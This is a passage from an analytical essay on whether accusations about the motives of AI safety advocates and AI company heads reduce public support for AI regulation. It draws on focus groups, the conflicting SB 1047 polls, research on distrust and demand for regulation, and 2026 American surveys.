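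Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the rounds took place weeks apart, so differences between the participants or in the news could also have affected the results. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their scores. Such groups are usually too small to represent conservatives or liberals, and people in a room can influence one another. The sessions are useful for generating ideas about what persuades people, but they can't measure how much a distrusted messenger reduces support for a cause. An experiment could do that by giving everyone the same account of the incident and randomly attributing it to a company head, an academic or nobody.

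Even so, the incident suggests a possible defence against motive attacks, which is to base the case for a rule on something that an AI model did. Altman's motives matter much less to such a case than to one that rests on his word. They still matter somewhat, because the public depends on somebody's account of what happened, and an opponent can say that the account is exaggerated.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

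The scripts also proposed six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a way to switch off their AI in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the conservatives could reject the company heads' warnings and still want the rules. This contradicts the last step in the claim about motive attacks, that lost trust reduces support. However, participants hadn't heard anyone accuse the three men of anything.

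One explanation is that people had other reasons for wanting the policies. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips, which is a reason to support export controls whatever one thinks of Amodei. People who have never heard of existential risk can still be annoyed by data centres, which the script listed among AI's current problems. Reporting incidents and having an off switch may sound like common sense. Attacking the people who warn of catastrophe should do little to reduce support for rules that people favour for such reasons. It could do more to reduce support for a rule that makes sense only if catastrophe is a real possibility, such as a ban on training more powerful models.

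Conservatives still disliked "more regulation" in general and accepted it only grudgingly, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that America would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Most of the doubts Engagious recorded were about whether regulation would work and whether other countries would follow. The memo mentions nobody who opposed a policy because of who proposed it.

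Engagious also tested an opposing script, with claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, solve its own energy problem and act as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. The arguments Engagious describes from this script are about the benefits of AI, not the motives of safety advocates, so its failure isn't evidence of how a personal attack would have done. It may help explain why opponents would resort to one, since attacking those who want to restrain AI may look like the better strategy if people don't believe the promises about it.

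### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

One attack on motives accuses the heads of AI companies of talking about extinction to distract the public from the harm their products already do. Experiments can test whether such talk distracts people, but they can't reveal what the executives intend.

In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggests that extinction would be a poor distraction, since it was the least effective theme for getting people involved. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of prominent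 figures signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction a global priority.

This weakens the accusation without disproving it. A company head could try to distract people and fail, or could succeed with a different audience, such as legislators. A committee that spends its hearings on future superintelligence has less time for discrimination or fraud, even if its members are as concerned about those as before. Asking the public how worried they are about each problem would not detect that.

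## California's SB 1047 and its conflicting polls

The experiments on AI messages took place outside any real fight over a safety law. California had such a fight in 2024 over a bill, SB 1047, and each side accused the other of acting for money. Pollsters who surveyed Californians about the bill that year found support ranging from 28% to 77%, but none of them tested whether the accusations affected support.

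### The bill and the accusations

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent AI from contributing to catastrophes, such as a biological attack that kills many people. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model had. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general could have sued a company for negligence before it did any harm. Amendments in August 2024 limited these lawsuits to cases where serious harm had happened or was imminent, as the think tank Brookings explains.

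The bill's co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive non-profit Economic Security Project Action. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

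Many critics objected to the bill itself, saying that its language was vague, that it would hurt small startups and that it could leave a few rich companies in control of AI (Fortune, 2024). Others attacked its backers. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* describes a billionaire-funded safety movement and lawmakers swayed by one-sided stories from the Center for AI Safety. The newsletter From the New World claimed that the bill served only the billionaire donors behind predictions of AI doom.

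The most specific accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. In July 2024, the news site Pirate Wires reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, which it called an AI safety compliance company, and suggested a conflict of interest. Hendrycks then gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sympathised with the bill. The experiments on climate researchers suggest that a step like this can restore an advocate's credibility. But no pollster asked about Hendrycks, and few voters would have known who he was.

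Many opponents also called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulator. This became harder to believe when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, but Astral Codex Ten complains that the accusers kept making the claim. If voters treat a sponsor's motives as evidence about a rule, this accusation should have persuaded only those who didn't know that the companies opposed the bill.

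Supporters of the bill also attacked their opponents' motives. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) accuses Andreessen Horowitz of lying about the bill and points out that the firm, which claimed to speak for small startups, had invested in OpenAI and Facebook. The firm had also backed a company founded by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent academic critic of the bill. In The American Prospect, Lovely counted $4.2 million in career donations from AI companies, their investors and other software firms to three members of Congress who opposed the bill.

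A Californian who followed the dispute closely would therefore have heard both sides called corrupt. The net effect could have been to raise or lower support for the bill, and voters may have been more willing to believe the supporters' accusations. In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 66% of likely voters already did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety.

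### Who paid for the polls

Nearly everyone who commissioned a poll wanted a particular result. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for the Binder survey. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which ran several polls, is a think tank that favours strict AI rules. AIPI's announcement of its July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, lists pressuring lawmakers as part of the institute's mission. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, thanked the governor for vetoing the bill (CalChamber, 2024). Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) says the group co-sponsored the bill.

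Only the last poll in the table had questions written by people from both sides. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, worked on it with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill.

| Dates in 2024 | Commissioned by | Position on the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Co-sponsor | 77% |
| 9 July | AIPI | In favour | 59% |
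| 4–5 August | AIPI | In favour | 65% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Against | 28% |
| Late August | AIPI | In favour | 70% |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action (national poll) | Co-sponsor | 78% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | One in favour, one against | 62% |

### How the wording changed the answers

The most striking conflict is between two polls from early August. AIPI's *Poll* reports that 65% of voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Less than a week later, the Chamber found 28% in support and 46% opposed, with the rest neutral. Both surveyed about 1,000 Californians online. Opinion can't have moved that far in a few days, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions.

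*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists the Chamber's questions in order. Before mentioning the bill, the Chamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. It then told them that SB 1047 would create a new state agency and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that, according to some people, such laws could drive companies and jobs out of California.

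The question left out safety tests, catastrophic harm and every argument for the bill. It was also misleading about startups, since few small companies could spend $100 million training one model. Wiener called it a manipulative "push poll" question, one meant to persuade people under the guise of a survey. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's language on penalties. Rosenblatt presents voters' fear for jobs as a finding of the survey, but those voters had just been told, in the question about the bill, that jobs were at risk.

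The co-sponsors' polls were one-sided in the opposite direction. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), run by YouGov, told 1,136 American voters that the bill would make companies test powerful AI systems before release. If tests showed that a system could help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The question included no argument against the bill, which 78% supported and 12% opposed. The Binder survey described the proposal in almost the same words and found almost the same support.

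The answer options also mattered. In the YouGov poll, 80% said Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill, compared with 52% in AIPI's July poll. But YouGov offered only "sign it" or "reject it", while AIPI let people say they weren't sure, and 34% did. Among the people in AIPI's poll who gave an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, almost the same share as in YouGov's.

Support for state regulation may have depended on whether the question mentioned inaction by Congress. The Chamber asked whether the federal government or the states should set AI policy, and people preferred the federal government by 51% to 25%. A month later, the joint poll by AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive. In that poll, 47% said it should, and 34% said only the federal government should regulate AI.

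These comparisons are not experiments, because the pollsters used different samples on different dates. Still, the 37-point gap in support in August is far larger than any effect of a sponsor's name or an accusation in the bigger experiments. Most people probably had no settled view of SB 1047 and answered based on what the pollster had just told them, which would leave plenty of room for a motive attack to change their answers. But the wording that went with the lowest support was about fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs, and the Chamber didn't mention who was behind the bill. The Chamber was free to make its question as damaging as it could, and presumably it expected practical objections to work well enough.

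### The closest any pollster came to a motive attack

None of the published questions included an accusation that the bill's backers were driven by malice, greed or a wish for power. The closest wording is in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the full results of the July poll. Respondents read arguments from both sides before giving their view of the bill, and the opponents' argument included a claim that supporters "are fear mongering". This means that supporters stir up fear, but it doesn't specify what they stand to gain. Respondents could also have taken it to mean that supporters exaggerate because they are frightened themselves.

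After reading this, 59% of respondents supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Republicans also supported it, by a narrower margin of 44% to 33%. Asked whose arguments they agreed with more, 57% chose the supporters' and 16% the opponents'. In early August, AIPI asked a question about the two sides' arguments that repeated the accusation of fear-mongering, and respondents sided with the supporters by 70% to 16%.

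A mild attack on the advocates, mixed with other criticisms, did not stop people from supporting the bill, but it may still have reduced support. Everyone in the July poll read the attack, so there is no comparison group to show how people would have answered without it.

The joint poll allows a very rough comparison. Its opening question also gave both sides' arguments but did not mention fear-mongering, and 62% supported the bill. Allowing for sampling error alone, support in the July poll could be anywhere from about nine points lower to three points higher. The questions also used different opposing arguments, and Wiener had amended the bill between the two polls. The accusation seems unlikely to have had a large effect, but this comparison can't rule out a loss of several points.

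Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August, while *Pirate Wires*, *Reason* and others were publishing their attacks. Sampling error would not usually produce a rise that large, and both questions opened with the same description of the bill. But by late August the amendments had met some of the critics' objections, and few ordinary voters would have read the articles. Support might also have risen further without the attacks.

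### A poll written by both sides

AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey that Colson and Ball wrote together and gave to 1,018 likely California voters. Weeks earlier, Ball had published a Pirate Wires article about the influence of effective altruists on the bill, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Both men approved the survey's wording, so neither could easily slant it.

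People considered the dispute in several ways:

| What people read | For the bill or its supporters | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the bill and a brief argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Longer arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Named backers and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

In the opening question, opponents said the bill could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which other developers can use and modify freely. Supporters said powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In the longer arguments, opponents added that lawmakers should focus on AI's current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government.

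The last version listed the bill's backers as most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large trade union. It listed the critics as Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many AI startups and investors.

The drop of 11 or even 22 points in the bill's margin can't be attributed to the names alone. Nobody was randomly assigned to see the names or not, so there is no way to separate their effect from the effect of the arguments. The opening question asked whether people supported the bill, while the later ones asked which side they agreed with more, and a person can support a bill and still find some of its critics' arguments stronger. The final question also added new objections, such as the claim that vague language and heavy requirements would burden startups.

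Even if the names did change people's opinions of the bill, it would be hard to tell why, because people saw both lists at once. Some might have turned against the bill because they disliked Musk (reactive devaluation). Others might have had no objection to its backers but trusted Pelosi more.

The results by party weakly support the second possibility. Democrats favoured the supporters' side by 61% to 24% after the longer arguments, but by only 50% to 32% when they saw the names. Among Republicans the figures hardly changed, from 46% against 35% to 47% against 38%. Both politicians named among the critics were well-known Democrats, so Democratic voters may have been following their own leaders, as Cohen's students did. The new arguments about startups could also explain some of the change, though it isn't obvious why they would affect Democrats more than Republicans.

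Colson and Ball could have turned the last question into an experiment by showing everyone the same arguments but showing the names to only a random half. With about 509 people in each half, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly nine points.

The survey did ask about the worry behind many accusations of regulatory capture. 54% of people were more concerned about bad actors using AI, and 31% were more concerned about power concentrating in big technology companies and closed-source models. They had already been told in the opening question that the bill might centralise the industry, and most supported it anyway. This suggests that the argument about capture did not turn most people against the bill when they also heard the other side. An accusation that the backers *wanted* to concentrate power might have reduced support more, but nobody asked about that.

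### Carbon taxes at the ballot box

A campaign can spend months repeating an opposing argument that a poll covers in two sentences, so support found in a poll may not last until a vote. Surveys had found majority support for carbon taxes, but Washington State voters rejected them in 2016 and 2018, in the first two American referendums on the subject.

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied how each precinct voted. They found that the prospect of higher energy costs partly explained the average voter's opposition. Ideology, which they measured by how the same precincts voted on other ballot measures, accounted for 90% of the variation between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version, which would have returned the revenue to taxpayers, while liberals preferred the 2018 version, which would have spent it on green projects.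 The researchers predict that neither version would pass in any other state, and conclude that surveys showing majority support can mislead.

The gap between surveys and votes doesn't prove that the opposing campaigns changed people's minds. Some people may support a carbon tax in principle but dislike the details of a particular one, and survey respondents may differ from voters. The results also don't show whether attacks on the motives of the tax's supporters played any part. Anderson and colleagues emphasise cost and ideology, and people could oppose the tax for either reason without distrusting its sponsors.

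A bill like SB 1047 might keep its support better than a carbon tax, because companies would bear the direct costs and voters would see no new charge on their household bills. The Chamber tried to offset this advantage by telling respondents that the bill could lead to job losses in California. In 2024, views of the bill were also less divided by ideology than the Washington votes seem to have been. In the joint poll, 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported it. A long public campaign could widen that gap, and 62% support among people who had read a few sentences would not guarantee a majority by the end of the campaign.

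### Why the veto says little about opinion

SB 1047 never faced such a vote. It passed both houses of the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The veto was one man's decision, so it can't show that the public had turned against the bill or that attacks on its backers had worked. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objects that the bill would regulate models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them, and he argues that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He doesn't mention public opinion. He also calls the bill "well-intentioned" and agrees with Wiener that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting, which suggests he didn't mean to endorse the accusations against the bill's supporters.

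Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't state. Astral Codex Ten suspects that he was repaying wealthy allies who opposed the bill, which is another motive attack and equally hard to check. Whatever his reasons, a politician can often reject a popular bill without losing much support if voters don't care much about it. When AIPI asked Californians in July how they would react if their state representative supported SB 1047, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference.

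## Distrust of AI companies and support for regulating them

Both sides in the fight over SB 1047 suspected AI companies of trying to shape the law for their own benefit. A voter who came to share that suspicion might oppose any law that an AI company supports, but might also decide that AI companies need more regulation.

The main argument against the claim that motive attacks reduce support for AI rules is that distrust can increase it. The heads of AI companies are unusual advocates because the rules they ask for would apply to their own companies. If one of them turns out to be a fraud, the case for inspecting that company gets stronger, whereas a climate scientist's fraud would give nobody more reason to want a carbon tax.

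### Why distrustful countries regulate more

Countries where people distrust one another tend to regulate business more heavily. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, offer a mathematical model that explains why people might want more regulation even from a government they think is corrupt. It works like this:

1. Everyone grows up either civic or uncivic, depending on what their family teaches them.
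2. Each person learns how much they could produce by starting a business, an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who don't start one do routine work, which counts as 0.
3. An uncivic person's business also harms society, for example by polluting. The harm, *e*, is greater than 1, so it always outweighs what the business produces. A civic person's business does no harm.
4. Society votes on whether people should need an official's permission to start a business.
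5. If they do, the officials come from the same population and can't tell who is civic. Civic officials refuse everyone. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe of ½, the price that earns them the most. Civic people won't pay, so the only businesses that open belong to uncivic people who can afford the bribe.

Let α be the share of people who are civic. Leaving out a tiny bonus that civic producers get in the model, society's net output is

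without regulation: A = ½ − (1 − α)e

with regulation: R = ½(1 − α)² × (¾ − e)

In the second formula, (1 − α)² is the chance that the applicant and the official are both uncivic. Half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and their businesses produce ¾ on average. If the harm is 1.5, for example, the results are:

| Share of people who are civic | Net output without regulation | Net output with regulation |
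|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

With these numbers, society is better off with regulation whenever fewer than about 63% of people are civic. Aghion and colleagues write that "Government is bad, but business is worse." Even when every official takes bribes, regulation still keeps out half of the harmful businesses.

Their data fit the model fairly well. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. People with no confidence at all in major companies were more supportive of the government taking more responsibility for people, though only by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market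 one, and people who distrusted the government were about 3 points more likely to say so.

These are correlations, and the survey questions concern the economy in general. In the model, officials may be corrupt, but regulation is always a barrier to business. The model leaves out the suspicion that a business wrote a rule for its own benefit, which is what people allege when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. Someone who believes that accusation could want the companies restrained and still think that this particular rule would help them.

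### Confidence in the government

People who distrust strangers often distrust politicians and officials too, so they may not want to give the government more power. Pitlik and Kouba (2014) tested this in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, using surveys of over 100,000 people in 37 developed countries. They measured support for intervention on a 0-to-1 index that combined answers to three questions, about state ownership, the government's responsibility for people and the value of competition.

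General trust in other people had almost no link to the index by itself. Whether people had greater confidence in the state than in companies mattered more. Someone with full confidence in major companies scored 0.093 lower than someone with none, after adjusting for country, age, income and other differences. Someone with full confidence in the state scored only 0.022 higher than someone with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

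Pitlik and Kouba suggest that a financial crisis that damages trust in companies will raise demand for regulation only if trust in the state does not fall even more. But in their estimates, demand for regulation is about four times as strongly linked to trust in companies as to trust in the state, so trust in the state would have to fall about four times as far to cancel the effect. The estimate for the state is too imprecise to rely on the exact ratio.

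A later analysis, Czeglédi's *Why does the confidence in companies* (2022), pooled results from many countries and found that only confidence in companies predicted demand for regulation. The link was stronger in more individualist countries, and the United States usually ranks among the most individualist.

Czeglédi's explanation is that people judge companies by their intentions, and overlook that competition can make selfish companies serve the public and that regulation can go wrong. Czeglédi thinks this is a mistake, but if many voters do reason this way, calling an AI company greedy could make them want to regulate it, even if the accuser hoped for the opposite.

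### Trust and support for slowing AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to look for similar patterns in attitudes to AI. Participants rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems such as chatbots, and how likely they thought AI was to cause harm, including human extinction. They also said how much they supported slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

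The table shows how much support differed, in standard deviations, between people who were one standard deviation apart on each measure but otherwise similar. Bullock and colleagues ran the analysis with and without perceived risk.

| Measure | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for perceived risk | Bans | Bans, adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
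| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies less were more supportive of slowing AI down, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether distrust caused this support. People who already want AI slowed down may distrust the companies because they are speeding it up.

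Fear of AI makes these figures especially hard to interpret. Adjusting for perceived risk halves the link between distrust of companies and support for slowing AI, and removes the link with support for bans. If distrust increases support partly by making people think AI is dangerous, the adjusted figures are too low. If people fear AI first and distrust its makers as a result, the unadjusted figures are too high. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish these two explanations.

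The positive link with trust in government depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, people who trusted the government more were very slightly less keen to slow AI (a correlation of −0.05), because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems. Two of the three questions about trust in government also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI or enforce rules on it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question directly about trust, the figures of 0.23 and 0.20 fell to 0.09.

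The survey also didn't measure trust in AI safety advocates or mention any company's support for the policies. Slowing AI and banning some of it sound like policies the government would impose on AI companies against their will, so it makes sense that people who distrust the companies would favor these policies. The same people might feel differently about a rule that an AI company had asked for.

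### What Americans thought of AI companies in 2026

By 2026, most Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies, and a large majority wanted rules for AI. The June survey that tested the effect of Bernie Sanders' name also included a question about the motives behind the rules AI companies propose for their own industry. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of the 1,690 participants thought these rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% thought the two motives were equally important, and 33% weren't sure.

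Forty-three percent of participants chose an answer that included the idea that companies shape regulations in their own favour, which is very close to the usual accusation of regulatory capture. Yet 89% supported making companies disclose safety test results, the same share supported independent review before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

Verasight doesn't say how the suspicious 43% answered the questions about rules. But only 11% of all participants opposed disclosure, so even if all the opponents were suspicious of the companies, about three quarters of the suspicious group must have supported it.

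People can suspect AI companies of using regulation for their own ends and still want regulation. This doesn't mean that suspicion makes them want it more. For example, if 75% of suspicious people and 100% of everyone else supported disclosure, suspicious people would be less likely to support it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports even more distrust in a September poll, with 74% of Americans having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. It also reports that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% were opposed. By the same arithmetic, at least four fifths of the people who distrusted the leaders must have supported the standards.

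When distrust is this common, fewer people are left who could be persuaded by an accusation. Most Americans also hold a specific belief about what AI companies want. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were encouraging AI use for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| To give themselves more power | 78% |
| To replace human workers | 78% |
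| To make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
| To make tasks easier for people | 68% |

When CBS News asked why companies promote AI, at least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both power and scientific advances. People who think companies have mixed motives can hear that a company wants power without concluding that all its proposals are tricks. However, the question was about promoting AI, and people may have a different view of why some companies ask for rules.

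Americans don't have much confidence in the government either. In the CBS poll, 67% (80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans) thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI is used appropriately. But when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. That resembles the choice in Aghion and colleagues' model, where people prefer flawed officials to unrestrained businesses. Some of the 67% in the CBS poll may also have expected the government to do too little, which is a reason to want more rules.

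### Rules written by companies or by the government

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports another June survey, in which 62% of 1,007 likely voters preferred safety standards set by the government, while 24% preferred standards that companies would write and check for themselves. Voters also preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Distrust of AI companies would be an obvious reason to choose the government in both cases, but the institute didn't ask voters whether they trusted the companies.

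The AI Policy Institute favours strict AI rules, but most of its survey questions, published in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), include an objection to them. Critics in the questions warn of red tape, slower innovation and too much government control, but none accuses the people behind the rules of greed or wanting power.

The closest thing to an attack on motives is in a question about a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Respondents read that opponents warn employees could leak company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns", which implies that some employees would lie about their motives. The bill still had 69% support, with 14% opposed. Because everyone read the warning, its effect on support is unknown. The warning was also about the employees who would use the law, not the senators who proposed it.

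In the institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing, well below the 89% who supported disclosing test results in Verasight's. The objections may have lowered support, but so may the answer options. The institute let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while Verasight let them choose only support or opposition. Among people who gave the institute an opinion, 85% supported testing. The high support that Verasight found therefore doesn't seem to depend on leaving out the usual objections. Accusations could still lower it, but neither pollster tested them.

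### Distrust of AI scientists

Many AI safety advocates are scientists rather than company heads, and Americans are wary of AI scientists too. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how American adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in February 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence was less than half as large (3.65 against 3.91). The public already has some doubts about AI scientists' honesty, so it should be easier to persuade people that an AI researcher is dishonest than that the researcher is incompetent.

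It is unclear whom people had in mind when they rated AI scientists. Most were probably thinking of the people who build AI, since the worst rating, 2.33, was for causing unintended consequences. Distrust of these people could be a reason to want rules. But a researcher who testifies for a safety law is also an AI scientist, and people may distrust her somewhat too. Walter and colleagues asked about federal funding for AI research, not rules, so their survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

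These opinions were also not very political. Ideology explained only 2% of the variation in overall ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists in 2023. The climate emails of 2009 reduced trust in scientists mostly among conservatives. Both liberals and conservatives might believe a similar accusation against AI researchers, at least until one party adopts it.

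### An accusation with two opposite effects

In an example with invented numbers, an AI company asks for a law that would let outsiders test every developer's most powerful models. Out of 1,000 people, 600 support the law and 400 don't. An opponent then says the company is only pretending to care about safety and really wants power. The opponent convinces 300 people, of whom 180 had supported the law and 120 had not.

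Some of the 180 supporters stop supporting the law because they no longer trust the company that asked for it. Some of the 120 people who didn't support it start to, because they want someone to oversee that company. Whether total support rises or falls depends on which of these groups is larger.

| Supporters who leave | Others who join | Net change | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (20% of 180) | 12 (10% of 120) | −24 | 57.6% |
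| 36 (20% of 180) | 36 (30% of 120) | 0 | 60.0% |
| 18 (10% of 180) | 36 (30% of 120) | +18 | 61.8% |

If 36 people stop supporting a law and 36 others start, a poll would find the same support as before, even though 72 people have changed their minds. An experiment could therefore find no average effect when there were two opposite effects that cancelled out. Researchers could look for them by asking separately whether people trust the sponsor, whether they want the company restrained and whether they think the law would restrain it.

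More generally, suppose that a share *p* of people support a law, and that a share *b* of both supporters and non-supporters believe the accusation. If a fraction *l* of the believing supporters leave and a fraction *j* of the other believers join, then

change in support = b × [(1 − p)j − pl]

The effects cancel when j/l = p/(1 − p). For a law with 60% support, the rate of joining has to be 1.5 times the rate of leaving. For a law with 89% support, it has to be about eight times as high, because only 11% of people are left to join. If 20% of the believers who supported such a law left and 30% of the believers who didn't support it joined, support would fall from 89% to about 85%.

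A very popular rule can therefore lose more supporters from an accusation than it can gain, even if distrust makes some people want more regulation. In practice, the rates at which people change sides would probably vary with the rule's popularity. Disclosure of safety tests may be so popular because it seems like common sense whoever proposes it, and few supporters would then abandon it because of an accusation. An accusation would also win over few of the 11% who oppose disclosure if they dislike regulation on principle.

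The effect also depends on what the accusation claims. If the opponent added that the law would shut out the company's smaller rivals, fewer people would probably start supporting the law, because it would no longer look like a way to restrain the company. Some supporters who wanted the company restrained might even stop supporting it.

The effect of an attack also depends on who is accused. Suppose the law's sponsor is a campaigner who doesn't build AI. Believing that she wants money or power gives people no reason to want AI models tested, so the law gains no supporters. If 36 supporters leave, support falls to 56.4%. The argument that distrust raises demand for rules therefore applies mainly to company heads, and attacks on independent scientists and campaigners could reduce support more.

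### Support for rules in general and for a particular rule

Most of the 2026 poll questions about rules didn't say who wrote the rules. Verasight asked about disclosure and outside review as general ideas, and separately asked why AI companies propose rules, but it didn't ask whether people would support a disclosure rule written by an AI company. The 43% who thought AI companies' proposals mainly benefit the companies could easily support disclosure in general but reject a company's version because they expect it to contain a loophole.

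Someone who rejects a rule because they distrust its author might want a stricter rule, a similar rule from a more trustworthy author, or no rule at all. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between the ban and safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. So some people who reject a rule out of distrust may end up wanting a tougher one. An opponent of regulation who attacks a company's motives could then defeat a moderate bill and increase demand for a ban.

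The dial tests suggest that people can reject company heads' warnings while supporting rules, but those participants didn't hear that a company had written the rules. To test whether hearing this would change support, researchers could show everyone the same law on AI testing and randomly vary whether they learn that an AI company wrote it and whether they hear an accusation against the company. Participants who opposed the law could then say whether they would prefer a stricter one, a weaker one or none.

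## The American dispute over slowing AI in 2026

From late 2025, senior figures in American politics and technology publicly accused AI safety advocates of greed and wanting power. Repeated polls show how public opinion on AI changed during this real campaign, but nobody randomly assigned who heard the accusations, so it is hard to tell whether the accusations caused any of the change.

### Accusations of regulatory capture

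On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was criticising both the effects of the rules and Anthropic's motives for wanting them.

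Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

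The next well-known accusation came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman. In 2026, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", just after Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Someone who believes that Anthropic uses fear to sell a product has reason to think the danger is exaggerated, which weakens the case for any rule. Sacks had instead accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules, and someone who believes him might only conclude that the rules Anthropic prefers are bad.

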